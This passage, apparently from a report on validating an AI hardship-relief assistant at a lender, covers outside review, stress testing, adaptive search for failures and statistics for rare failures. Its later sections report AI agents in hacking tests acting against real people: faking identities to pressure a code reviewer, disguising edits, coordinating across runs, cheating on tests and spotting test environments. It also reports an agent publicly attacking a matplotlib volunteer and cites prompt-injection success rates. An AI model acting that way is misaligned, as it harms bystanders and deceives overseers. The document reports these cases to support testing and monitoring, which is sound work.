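A third review followed in November, with much more access to non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not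 on what it had observed from current ones.

In all three reviews, METR accepted the overall conclusion but criticised the reasoning, the evidence or the judgement about a threshold. A risk committee that recorded only whether its validators agreed with the developers would miss these criticisms, which are the most useful part of such reviews.

### What testing and preparation turned up

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions could be from about 11% to 35%.

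The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. The result may therefore be due more to the test conditions than to the testers' independence. It also shows that a validator's tests can do harm. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests.

Preparing for an outside review can reveal a problem before the reviewer finds anything. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, and it found three. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed that the search had missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the missed transcripts contained a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts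 and found no others as serious. An outside partner had built the tests behind all four cases, so involving outsiders can also introduce mistakes.

Some problems are easier to find with internal access. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on conversations from its human-feedback platforms. Constantin reports that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that stopped the filters from blocking also turned off the logging, so a validator who checked only the logs would have seen nothing wrong. A validator of the hardship assistant should check its settings as well as its logs.

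### Do AI agents add anything to validation?

Skilled validators are scarce, so banks are considering AI agents to help them read developers' documents, run tests and draft findings. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, argues that measuring an agent's benefit against the old manual process is misleading. A bank that introduces an agent usually also digitises its evidence and automates its routine tests, so some of the measured improvement comes from ordinary software.

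Under the proposed solution, the bank first compares manual validation with an automated process that uses no language model. It then adds an agent to that process and credits the agent only with faults that the automated tests did not report.

Ahmadi Achachlouei tried the scoring method on six versions of an invented credit scorecard, which contained five faults in total. In one version, a wrong weight turned a refusal into an acceptance. In another, the developers claimed their default predictions were accurate enough, although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults and the model had predicted 20. Ordinary automated tests found three of the five faults, including the wrong weight, but not the poor predictions.

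The experiment tested whether the scoring could distinguish good reviewing from bad. It used five scripted reviewers with fixed behaviour and no AI agents.

| Scripted reviewer | Faults found (of 5) | Faults the automated tests missed (of 2) | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 5 | 2 | None |
| Repeats the automated findings | 3 | 0 | None |
| Asks for more evidence every time | 3 | 0 | 12 unnecessary requests |
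| Reports harmless differences as faults | 3 | 0 | 9 false alarms out of 14 |
| Believes the developers | 3 | 0 | Endorses all 3 false statements |

The four flawed reviewers look equally good on a simple count of faults found, and each seems to have found most of the faults. But none of them found anything that the ordinary software missed. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added an automated test for the poor predictions, the reviewer that only repeated the automated findings went from three faults to four, although its behaviour had not changed.

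This shows that the scoring can distinguish behaviours its author designed to be different, but it is not evidence that a real agent would help. A real agent's mistakes would also be less clear-cut. Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes a pilot in which two validators would score 24 outputs from a real agent without knowing which process produced them.

The paper also calculates how much time an agent must save to pay for itself. If setting it up costs $100,000, each validation costs another $100 to run, and staff time costs $150 an hour, a bank that does ten validations must save more than 67 hours on each. With 50 validations, the figure falls to 14 hours. A full validation takes the lender 40 working days. An agent that saved two of those days each time would pay for itself over 50 validations but not over ten.

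The experiment also gives some evidence in favour of self-review. Earlier versions of the scoring software passed all their own checks, 62 out of 62 in one case, despite containing defects that made results misleading. The author and an AI assistant found nine such defects without an independent auditor, but it is not known how many more an auditor would have found.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned tools to independent or internal review. The sepsis studies differ in their patients as well as their evaluators, and the violence-risk studies differ in many ways besides who wrote them. The METR reviews do not show what an equally skilled team inside Anthropic would have found with the same documents and time.

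A fair trial would give independent and internal reviewers similar tools, the same access and the same number of days. In the lender's small exercise with planted faults, independent reviewers found 60% of the serious flaws and internal reviewers found 20%. A trial would need about 23 flawed tools in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. If only one tool in ten has a serious flaw, this means reviewing about 460 tools in total, far more than most lenders have.

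Planting one flaw in each tool would reduce the number to 46. Several banks could contribute copies of their tools, and a supervisor could plant the flaws and assign the reviewers at random. Having both kinds of reviewer examine every copy separately would reduce the number further, because each flaw would then allow a direct comparison between them.

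## How stress tests search for failures

Even an independent reviewer will miss a flaw if the tests never trigger it. Developers usually measure a model's average accuracy on a held-out test set, which is data similar to the training data but not used in training. Average accuracy is a good guide to how the model handles ordinary cases. Stress tests expose the tool to conditions deliberately harsher or stranger than expected use in order to find failures.

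Average accuracy can hide a serious fault that affects a small group. Suppose 1% of the lender's applicants are seasonal workers, and the assistant wrongly refuses half of them and makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy would be 99.5%, yet it would wrongly refuse 1,000 people a year. A random test set of 500 applications would include only about five from seasonal workers.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

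The same training process can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training, can affect which of these models the developers get.

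Epidemic forecasting gives a simple example. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.4 a day if β is 0.5 and D is 10, but also if β is 0.9 and D is 2. Both pairs fit early case counts equally well. But in the standard model, about 48% of the population would be infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 12% with the second.

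To see whether this happens in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image-recognition model that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and 30 copies of a larger model. They tested all of them on ordinary photographs and on harder ones. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

| Photographs | Smaller model | Larger model |
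|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Unfamiliar settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The drop in average accuracy shows that the harder photographs were difficult for every copy. The larger spread shows underspecification, because copies that performed almost identically on the standard test differed more on the harder photographs. A copy's score on the standard test did not reliably predict how well it would handle pixelation or blur.

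Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more in accuracy on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. In another experiment, 100 language models rated the similarity of sentences about equally well, but differed widely in how closely their ratings followed the share of women in each occupation.

These models are old and far weaker than current ones, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the problem is today. The cause could still apply to any model whose developers choose between versions mainly by their scores on standard tests. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that a stress test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to its design or training method. The lender therefore needs to rerun the stress tests on each new version of the rented model, even if the supplier reports unchanged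 benchmark scores.

Some failures under stress come from the training data rather than from underspecification. For example, some skin-cancer models have relied on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious spots. Any copy trained on photographs with these markings would tend to learn the same shortcut, so developers need different data. When the cause is underspecification, some copies may already behave well, and developers can use stress tests to choose between them.

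### The main kinds of stress test

| Kind of test | What the lender's validators do | What they measure | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Change a detail that should not matter, such as spelling | How often the decision changes | Mistakes that affect both versions |
| Results by subgroup | Split the test cases by type of income, language or age | Gaps in wrongful refusals between groups | Groups that nobody thought to separate |
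| Shifted data | Use applications from another region, period or type of hardship | Loss of accuracy compared with ordinary cases | Changes without precedent |
| Missing or corrupted data | Remove payslips or blur scans | Refusals where the assistant should have asked for the document | Data that is wrong but plausible |
| Heavy load | Send ten times the usual number of applications | Delays, lost applications and changed decisions | Problems that build up over weeks |
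| Failed components | Disconnect the customer records or document reader | Whether the assistant passes the case to a person | Unusual combinations of faults |
| Hostile users | Ask skilled testers to try to misuse the assistant | How often they succeed, and with what effect | Methods the testers do not know |
| Long tasks | Run whole cases over many messages | How many end correctly, and where the others went wrong | Errors that appear only in even longer cases |

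Results by subgroup are often inconclusive because the groups are small. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten copies of a skin-condition model across skin types. Chance could easily explain the differences between copies for one skin type, which had only 109 images, but the differences looked more systematic for another, which had 798. If the lender tested 50 seasonal workers and found two wrongful refusals, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%. Validators should write or collect extra cases for small groups that matter.

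Credit data shifted during the pandemic. In 2020 many people lost their jobs, but government support and payment holidays kept many of them from defaulting. A model trained on data in which job losses led to defaults would therefore have predicted too many defaults. The lender can test its assistant on shifted data, such as applications made after a flood or a factory closure. But these tests cover only the shifts that validators think of, and few validators in 2019 would have thought to combine mass unemployment with low defaults.

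RISED, the set of pre-release tests that Bellibatlu and colleagues designed for clinical tools, combines several of these kinds. It has five parts:

- reliability, which is whether predictions stay the same when the same facts are recorded differently
- inclusivity, which is whether accuracy is similar across groups
- sensitivity, which is how many decisions flip when staff move the alert threshold
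- equity, which compares predictions with patients' actual needs
- deployability, which covers speed and the consistency of explanations

Most parts end in a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, based on a set threshold and a confidence interval, but the equity part is only diagnostic.

On 99,492 records from US hospitals, a model passed the reliability test easily, but its AUC differed by 0.262 between groups of patients, and moving the threshold gave a flip rate of up to 49.1%. The highest flip rate in the study, 64.2%, came from a 2024 health survey that had dropped its questions on blood pressure and cholesterol. Tests on another survey with complete health information gave inconclusive verdicts instead of failures. Missing data may explain the difference, but the second survey also covered a different disease and had under a tenth as many people, which makes an inconclusive verdict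 more likely. Bellibatlu and colleagues found similar failures outside medicine, in data on credit and income.

The lender could isolate the effect of missing data by deleting one item at a time from the 460 past applications on which its two hardship officers agreed. With 12 items per application, that makes 5,520 tests. The assistant should ask for a missing payslip, so a refusal would count as a failure even if the borrower turned out not to qualify.

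Validators also need to check the assistant's decisions when they test heavy load, because response times alone can be misleading. A sharp rise in interest rates might bring thousands of applications a day instead of the usual 550 or so. If the records system slowed down and returned a blank page, the assistant might treat the borrower as having no account and quickly send a refusal. Deliberately disconnecting components would expose the same fault. If the assistant depends on eight components, validators could test all eight single failures and all 28 combinations of two failures.

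Hostile testing has to allow for people who want the tool to fail. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, explain that language models do not reliably separate their instructions from other text they read. An agent can therefore mistake text in an outsider's document for a command. They cite a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which such attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4. That model is now several generations old, and attackers have had time to improve, so the figure is a poor guide to current risk. A hostile borrower would probably seek relief without qualifying for it, so the lender would have to count undeserved grants as well as wrongful refusals in these tests.

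Long tasks matter because an agent's errors can compound between human checks. Suppose the assistant takes 12 steps to decide an application and gets each one right 99.9% of the time. If the errors are independent and it never corrects one, about 1.2% of applications will contain a mistake, or roughly 2,400 a year. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, and a good agent will notice some of them, but one early misreading can spoil every later step. Testing the steps separately would not show whether the agent catches its mistakes or how an early one affects the rest of the task.

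### Adaptive stress testing

In all of these tests, a person chooses the conditions. Random sampling avoids this, but may need an enormous number of runs to reach a rare failure. A computer can also search for failures directly, although many of the failures it finds will be irrelevant. In a driving simulator, for example, an oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment and cause a crash that no system could avoid.

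*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that searches for the most likely way for a tool to fail. The method needs a simulator that contains the tool and its surroundings, and a set of disturbances, such as gusts of wind or other pilots' manoeuvres, with a probability for each. A search algorithm then chooses disturbances to try to make the tool fail.

The aim is to

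maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁), subject to sₙ ∈ E

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t, sₜ is the simulation's state at that step, and p(xₜ | sₜ) is how likely the disturbance is in that state. E is the set of failure states. The product is the likelihood of the whole sequence, and the condition requires the sequence to end in a failure.

At each step, the search receives a reward of log p(xₜ | sₜ), which is lower for less likely disturbances. The sum of these logs is the log of the product of the step probabilities, so the most likely sequence has the highest total. If the run ends without a failure, the search receives a penalty of d, the distance by which the tool avoided one. If the run ends in a failure, the search receives a fixed reward, which can be zero. Because d shrinks as runs come closer to failure, it can guide the search before any failure is found.

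If this penalty is too small, the search can rank a near miss above a real failure. Suppose one sequence has a likelihood of one in 1,000 and ends in a failure, for a total reward of −6.9. Another has a likelihood of one in ten and narrowly avoids failure, with a d of 2, for a total of −4.3, so it ranks higher. Multiplying the penalty by ten lowers the second total to −22.3, and the real failure then ranks first.

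Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which runs the simulation many times and concentrates on the most promising choices while occasionally trying others. The search doesn't require access to the tool's internals. It can control the simulator by choosing the seeds for its random number generator, and reusing the same seeds reproduces a failure exactly. The search returns the most likely failure it found, but a likelier one may exist.

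### Near-collisions in simulated flights

Lee and colleagues tried the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots always obeyed, but took five seconds to respond to a first instruction and three seconds for later ones.

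The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. Lee and colleagues also gave random sampling the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, and it found none. They deliberately started the aircraft on course to come close, so the 18% is not a failure rate for real flights.

In one near-collision, the two aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot responded to an instruction to climb, so the pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft from below. Several of the failures with three aircraft happened because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. Sometimes all three received conflicting messages, so none of them moved out of the way. The developers already knew about this fault, but the search found it independently.

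A variant of the method searches for situations where one system fails and another does not. Lee and colleagues ran it on 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best sequences from each. They found 28 near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace, and 39 that happened only with TCAS. In other simulations, ACAS X had reduced the chance of a near-collision by 17% to 54%, but the search added examples of where it did worse. ACAS X tends to warn pilots later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. When its supplier updates the rented model, the lender could use the same approach to search for applications that only the new version wrongly refuses.

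Later researchers changed the search method and the reward. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) rewards severity as well as likelihood, whereas Lee and colleagues treated all failures as equally bad. Severity matters little for the lender's assistant, because every wrongful refusal costs the lender the same, but it would matter for a tool that sets loan sizes.

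The results depend on how realistic the simulator is. The ACAS X simulator left out early warnings that make pilots more alert, so sudden manoeuvres are probably rarer in real flights than in the simulator. When a search ended without a near-collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

### When the tool is a language model

The lender could build a similar search for its assistant, with a second language model playing the borrower. Several parts of the method would have to change.

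The hardest part is estimating how likely a letter is. A language model can calculate the probability of its own words, but this does not measure how often real borrowers write such things. Long letters would also look less likely than short ones because they contain more words. A better approach is to search over the facts of each case, using frequencies from past applications to estimate how likely those facts are, and have the second model turn them into a letter.

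Suppose 10% of applicants have irregular incomes, 20% of those leave out a payslip, and 5% of that group apply during parental leave. All three would apply to one application in 1,000, or 200 a year. If the assistant wrongly refused both these applicants and a rarer group of five a year, the search should report the larger group first.

An aircraft simulator can measure the distance between two planes, but the lender has no direct way to measure whether a refusal is wrong. It could avoid this problem by simulating only borrowers who clearly qualify under its policy, so that every refusal would be a failure. Someone would still have to check a sample of the letters, because the second model might leave out a fact that the borrower needed to qualify.

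Validators also need a way to tell whether the search is getting closer to a failure. They could run each application 20 times and treat one with three refusals as closer to a failure than one with none. This takes 20 times as many runs, although validators need repeated runs anyway. If the supplier does not let customers fix the random seed, the lender cannot replay a failure exactly and should save every transcript.

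The simulated borrower may also be too easy to deal with. Language models tend to write clear, complete letters, while a person who has just lost a job may send three confused messages and a photograph of half a payslip. The lender could mix simulated and real letters and ask staff to identify the simulated ones. If staff usually can, the simulated letters differ noticeably from real ones, though the difference may not affect decisions.

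Developers already use simulations to look for bad behaviour by agents. Anthropic (2026) tested models from six companies, including its own, in simulated scenarios, looking for serious cases in which agents acted against people's intentions. The researchers were trying to provoke such behaviour, so the results do not measure how common it is in ordinary use. It has also happened outside simulations, when a volunteer rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him to change his mind.

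### Misleading results

A stress test can exaggerate a tool's faults if its cases could never happen. Lee and colleagues were unsure whether aircraft could reach the starting position of one of their near-collisions. Adding likelihood to the search helps if the probabilities are about right. The lender could also ask an experienced hardship officer whether each failing application looks like one a borrower might send.

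Automated graders cause a different problem, because they can miss failures and flag correct decisions. Suppose the lender runs 10,000 stress cases, the assistant wrongly refuses 20 borrowers, and a grading model checks every decision. If the grader catches 18 of the 20 but also flags 1% of the correct decisions, it will flag about 118 cases, of which only about 15% are real failures. Staff can read 118 cases and discard the false alarms. Finding the two missed failures among nearly 9,900 passes is much harder, which is another reason to test the grader first on refusals already known to be wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a statistical framework for measuring how reliable such graders are.

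A model can also score well by cheating or because the test is flawed. AISI looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability and found that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which suggests that training methods affect cheating more than ability does. The lender's assistant might get a perfect score because someone left the officers' decisions in the test records. Reading a sample of transcripts, including successful ones, is the simplest way to catch these problems.

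### Models that notice they are being tested

A model that recognises it is being tested might behave better than it would in production, and tests are difficult to hide. In April 2026, AISI described placing an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and taking steps to conceal that the sandbox belonged to the institute. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity.

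The assistant might easily recognise the lender's tests if, for example, the borrowers all have invented account numbers and apply within the same minute. To check whether this affects its decisions, validators could run 1,000 applications twice, once with realistic details and once with obvious signs of a test. If the assistant wrongly refused 50 borrowers in the realistic version and 20 in the other, validators should not trust results from tests it can recognise. Equal results would be reassuring, but the assistant might have recognised both versions. Asking the assistant whether it noticed a test provides only weak evidence, because it may not disclose that it did.

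Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that no real people are involved. Anthropic reports that in the four cases where its models broke into real systems during hacking tests, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Their instructions gave them good reason to think, at least at first, that no real person could be affected.

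### The July 2026 incident

AISI's own hacking test went wrong in July 2026. The institute had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two.

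In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the person reviewing the code, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but this was partly because people who had not agreed to take part in a test were alert.

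Part of the explanation is that some tasks were faulty. Mistakes in the instructions led agents in several runs to believe wrongly that they could not solve the task within its limits. But agents in some other runs broke the limits even though they had everything they needed. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing internet access, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before.

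The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The nine runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test were therefore not independent, so the true rate under these conditions is more uncertain than a simple calculation would show. Validators who want independent results should reset, between runs, everything an agent can reach, which is impossible if it can post on the public internet.

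Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations to test whether the model behaved this way because it thought its targets were simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that is too quick to decide that people are imaginary could make the same mistake in production.

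The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Monitoring designed for the test itself might have caught the problem days earlier, but AISI had none. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says this failure was common to recent incidents at several organisations: "You just don't test without monitoring." The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn defends the experiment as good science, but agrees that it needed purpose-built monitoring from the start.

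AISI is now adding real-time monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended. AISI (2026) argues in its October follow-up that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The lender can apply the same rule more easily. Its assistant needs customer records and a way to send letters. During stress tests, the records can be copies with the personal details replaced, and the letters can go to a folder that only the validators can open.

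## How to estimate failures too rare to see in testing

Stress tests show how the assistant can fail, but not how often it will, because validators deliberately choose difficult cases. The lender also needs to know the rate, since it tolerates no more than two wrongful refusals in 200,000 decisions a year. An assistant that made ten times as many would still have about a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 ordinary tests without a wrongful refusal.

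### What a clean test run shows

Let p be the share of applications that the assistant wrongly refuses. If validators test it on n applications, picked independently and at random from the kind it will face in production, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

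p ≈ 3/n

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Wrongful refusals a year |
|---|---|---|
| 460 | 0.65% | 1,300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2 |

The first row covers the 460 past applications on which the lender's two hardship officers agreed. A tool could get all of them right and still wrongly refuse 1,300 applications a year.

An assistant with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this assistant's failure rate is at or below the limit.

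With one failure, the lender needs about 474,000 tests to support the same limit, and with two it needs about 630,000. Validators should decide beforehand how many failures they will allow. If they plan 300,000 tests and extend the run to 474,000 only when a failure occurs, an assistant that fails at exactly the tolerated rate has almost an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

To have a good chance of passing, the assistant also has to be much more reliable than the lender requires. An assistant that fails once in a million decisions would have a 74% chance of getting through 300,000 tests without a failure. It would have a 92% chance of passing if the lender ran 474,000 tests and allowed one failure.

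The lender receives 300,000 applications in 18 months, but software can process that many test cases in days. Finding out which decisions were wrong is much harder. If two officers each spent ten minutes on every case, the review would take 100,000 staff hours. They could skip cases where the assistant granted relief, since those cannot be wrongful refusals. Using only simulated borrowers who clearly qualify would avoid most of this work. If half of real applicants qualify, 150,000 such tests would be enough, because the other half cannot be wrongly refused. But the assistant probably makes most of its mistakes on borderline cases, which these tests would leave out.

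### Evidence for very safe systems

Some systems have to be safer than any practical amount of ordinary testing could prove. In 2013, US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet, because the two rates would be close.

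Measuring a failure rate takes more evidence than showing that the rate is below a limit. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating a rate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures. An assistant that fails once in 100,000 decisions would need about 9.6 million tests to produce that many.

The numbers are more extreme for aircraft. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

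Developers usually fix bugs as they find them, and some use the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the software will become. These predictions are of limited help with very rare failures. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to the first six bugs in one program and found that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and that the last one would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

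*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that testers tend to find the common faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the software less. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

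This difficulty helps explain why the aviation standard DO-178 grades developers' work instead of setting a failure rate for software. Littlewood and Strigini recount that its drafters concluded no available method could support such a number with enough confidence. IEC 61508, the standard for automatic protection systems, does set numerical targets. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

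The lender's target of one failure in 100,000 is much easier to test. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that testing can work even for very demanding targets if a system receives inputs slowly in real use and much faster in tests. The assistant handles about 550 applications a day, and the lender could test many copies at once. A supplier whose model answers billions of requests has a harder problem, because a failure too rare to appear in 300,000 tests could still happen thousands of times a day.

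### What earlier evidence can add

The lender may already have some evidence about the assistant before testing starts. Bayesian statistics offers a way to use it, by starting with a belief about the failure rate and updating it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini first considered an observer with no useful prior knowledge. After n clean tests, this observer would put the chance that the next m uses are also free of failures at

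n / (n + m)

After any clean run, the chance that the next run of the same length will also be clean is therefore only 50%. After 3,000 clean tests, the assistant would have a 1.5% chance of making no wrongful refusals in a year, and about a 4% chance of making no more than the two allowed. After 300,000 clean tests, these chances rise to 60% and 94%.

Earlier evidence can reduce the number of new tests needed. In a simple version of the method, this evidence counts as b extra clean tests, and the 95% limit becomes 3/(b + n). Suppose the lender ran an earlier version of the assistant for a year, checked every refusal and found none wrong. If it set b at 200,000, it would need only 100,000 clean tests of the new version. If it halved b to 100,000 because the two versions differ, it would need 200,000.

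The weight is hard to choose because, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out, nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A developer's good record also proves less than people tend to assume. If we know nothing else about a developer whose n previous products all met their target, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. That is encouraging, but far too low to support a claim of one failure in 100,000.

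A strong prior belief can also determine almost the entire estimate. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000 hours, essentially has to believe that from the start. Validators who present a Bayesian estimate should therefore also report the result without the prior evidence, so that the risk committee can see how much the estimate depends on it.

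Another option is to design the process so that the software can be less reliable. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British guidance for nuclear plants did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Plants that required more protection had to get it from separate safety systems. At the lender, a person could review every refusal. If reviewers caught 90% of wrongful refusals, the assistant could make 20 of them a year and the lender would stay within its tolerance. Supporting that rate takes 30,000 clean tests instead of 300,000, although the lender would also have to test the reviewers.

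### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by using failure-prone cases more often than they occur in real life, then correcting for this in the result. Let f(x) be the share of real applications that are of type x, and g(x) their share of the tests. Each failure then gets a weight of f(x)/g(x), and

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of all failures) / n

In the earlier example, one in 1,000 applicants has an irregular income, leaves out a payslip and applies during parental leave, so 10,000 random tests would include about ten such applicants. If the assistant wrongly refused 1% of this group and nobody else, those tests would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure. Validators could instead take half of the 10,000 tests from this group.

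| | This group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real applications | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of tests | 50% | 50% |
| Number of tests | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Weight of each failure | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Failures found | 50 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 100,000. That is two wrongful refusals a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 2.6. Random testing would need millions of cases to be this precise.

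But this interval covers only the group that validators already suspected was at risk. For everyone else, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.06% after 5,000 tests without a failure, or about 120 wrongful refusals a year. The estimate also depends on knowing how common the group is. If it made up 0.3% of applications instead of 0.1%, the true number of wrongful refusals in the group would be six a year.

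In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether a computer could find the failure-prone inputs by itself. They estimated how often random text of a given kind, such as scraps of computer code, would make each of three small language models choose a particular word or word fragment next. To approximate the true probabilities, they first ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per kind of text. They then tested each estimation method, limited to 65,536 runs, on outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

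Two versions of importance sampling gave the best estimates, beating two methods that extrapolate from patterns in the model's internal calculations, one of which did barely better than a constant guess. But importance sampling has to find at least one input that causes the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work out which text leads to a given result, even though its probability is easy to calculate.

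Two years later, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examined this weakness. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no example and returned an estimate of zero. The earlier study had adjusted its estimates using the true probabilities, which someone testing a real system would not know.

Parulekar and Liu instead split one rare event into a series of more common ones. If a failure requires passing through five stages, and one case in ten gets through each, the failure rate is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Estimating a one-in-ten chance five times takes far fewer runs than waiting for the whole sequence to happen. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat its strongest rival, one of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods, on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third.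 Wu and Hilton's method could do better when underestimates were penalised more heavily, because its estimates tended to be too high. The lender might prefer that kind of error, since an underestimate could lead it to release a dangerous tool.

These experiments concerned single words from very small models, whereas the lender's assistant exchanges letters with borrowers. They also required access to the model's internals, which the lender does not have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that needs only the ability to send prompts and read the responses. The study applied the method to ten open models and to commercial ones. The estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever both were available, but the study did not check them for much rarer behaviour, where the method would be most useful. Ties between scores can also bias the estimates,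 which could be a problem if the lender scored each decision only as right or wrong.

### Rare responses to the same request

A language model can respond differently to the same request, so one safe answer does not rule out a harmful one later. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of requests. For 74% of the requests, at least one of 10,000 sampled responses was harmful.

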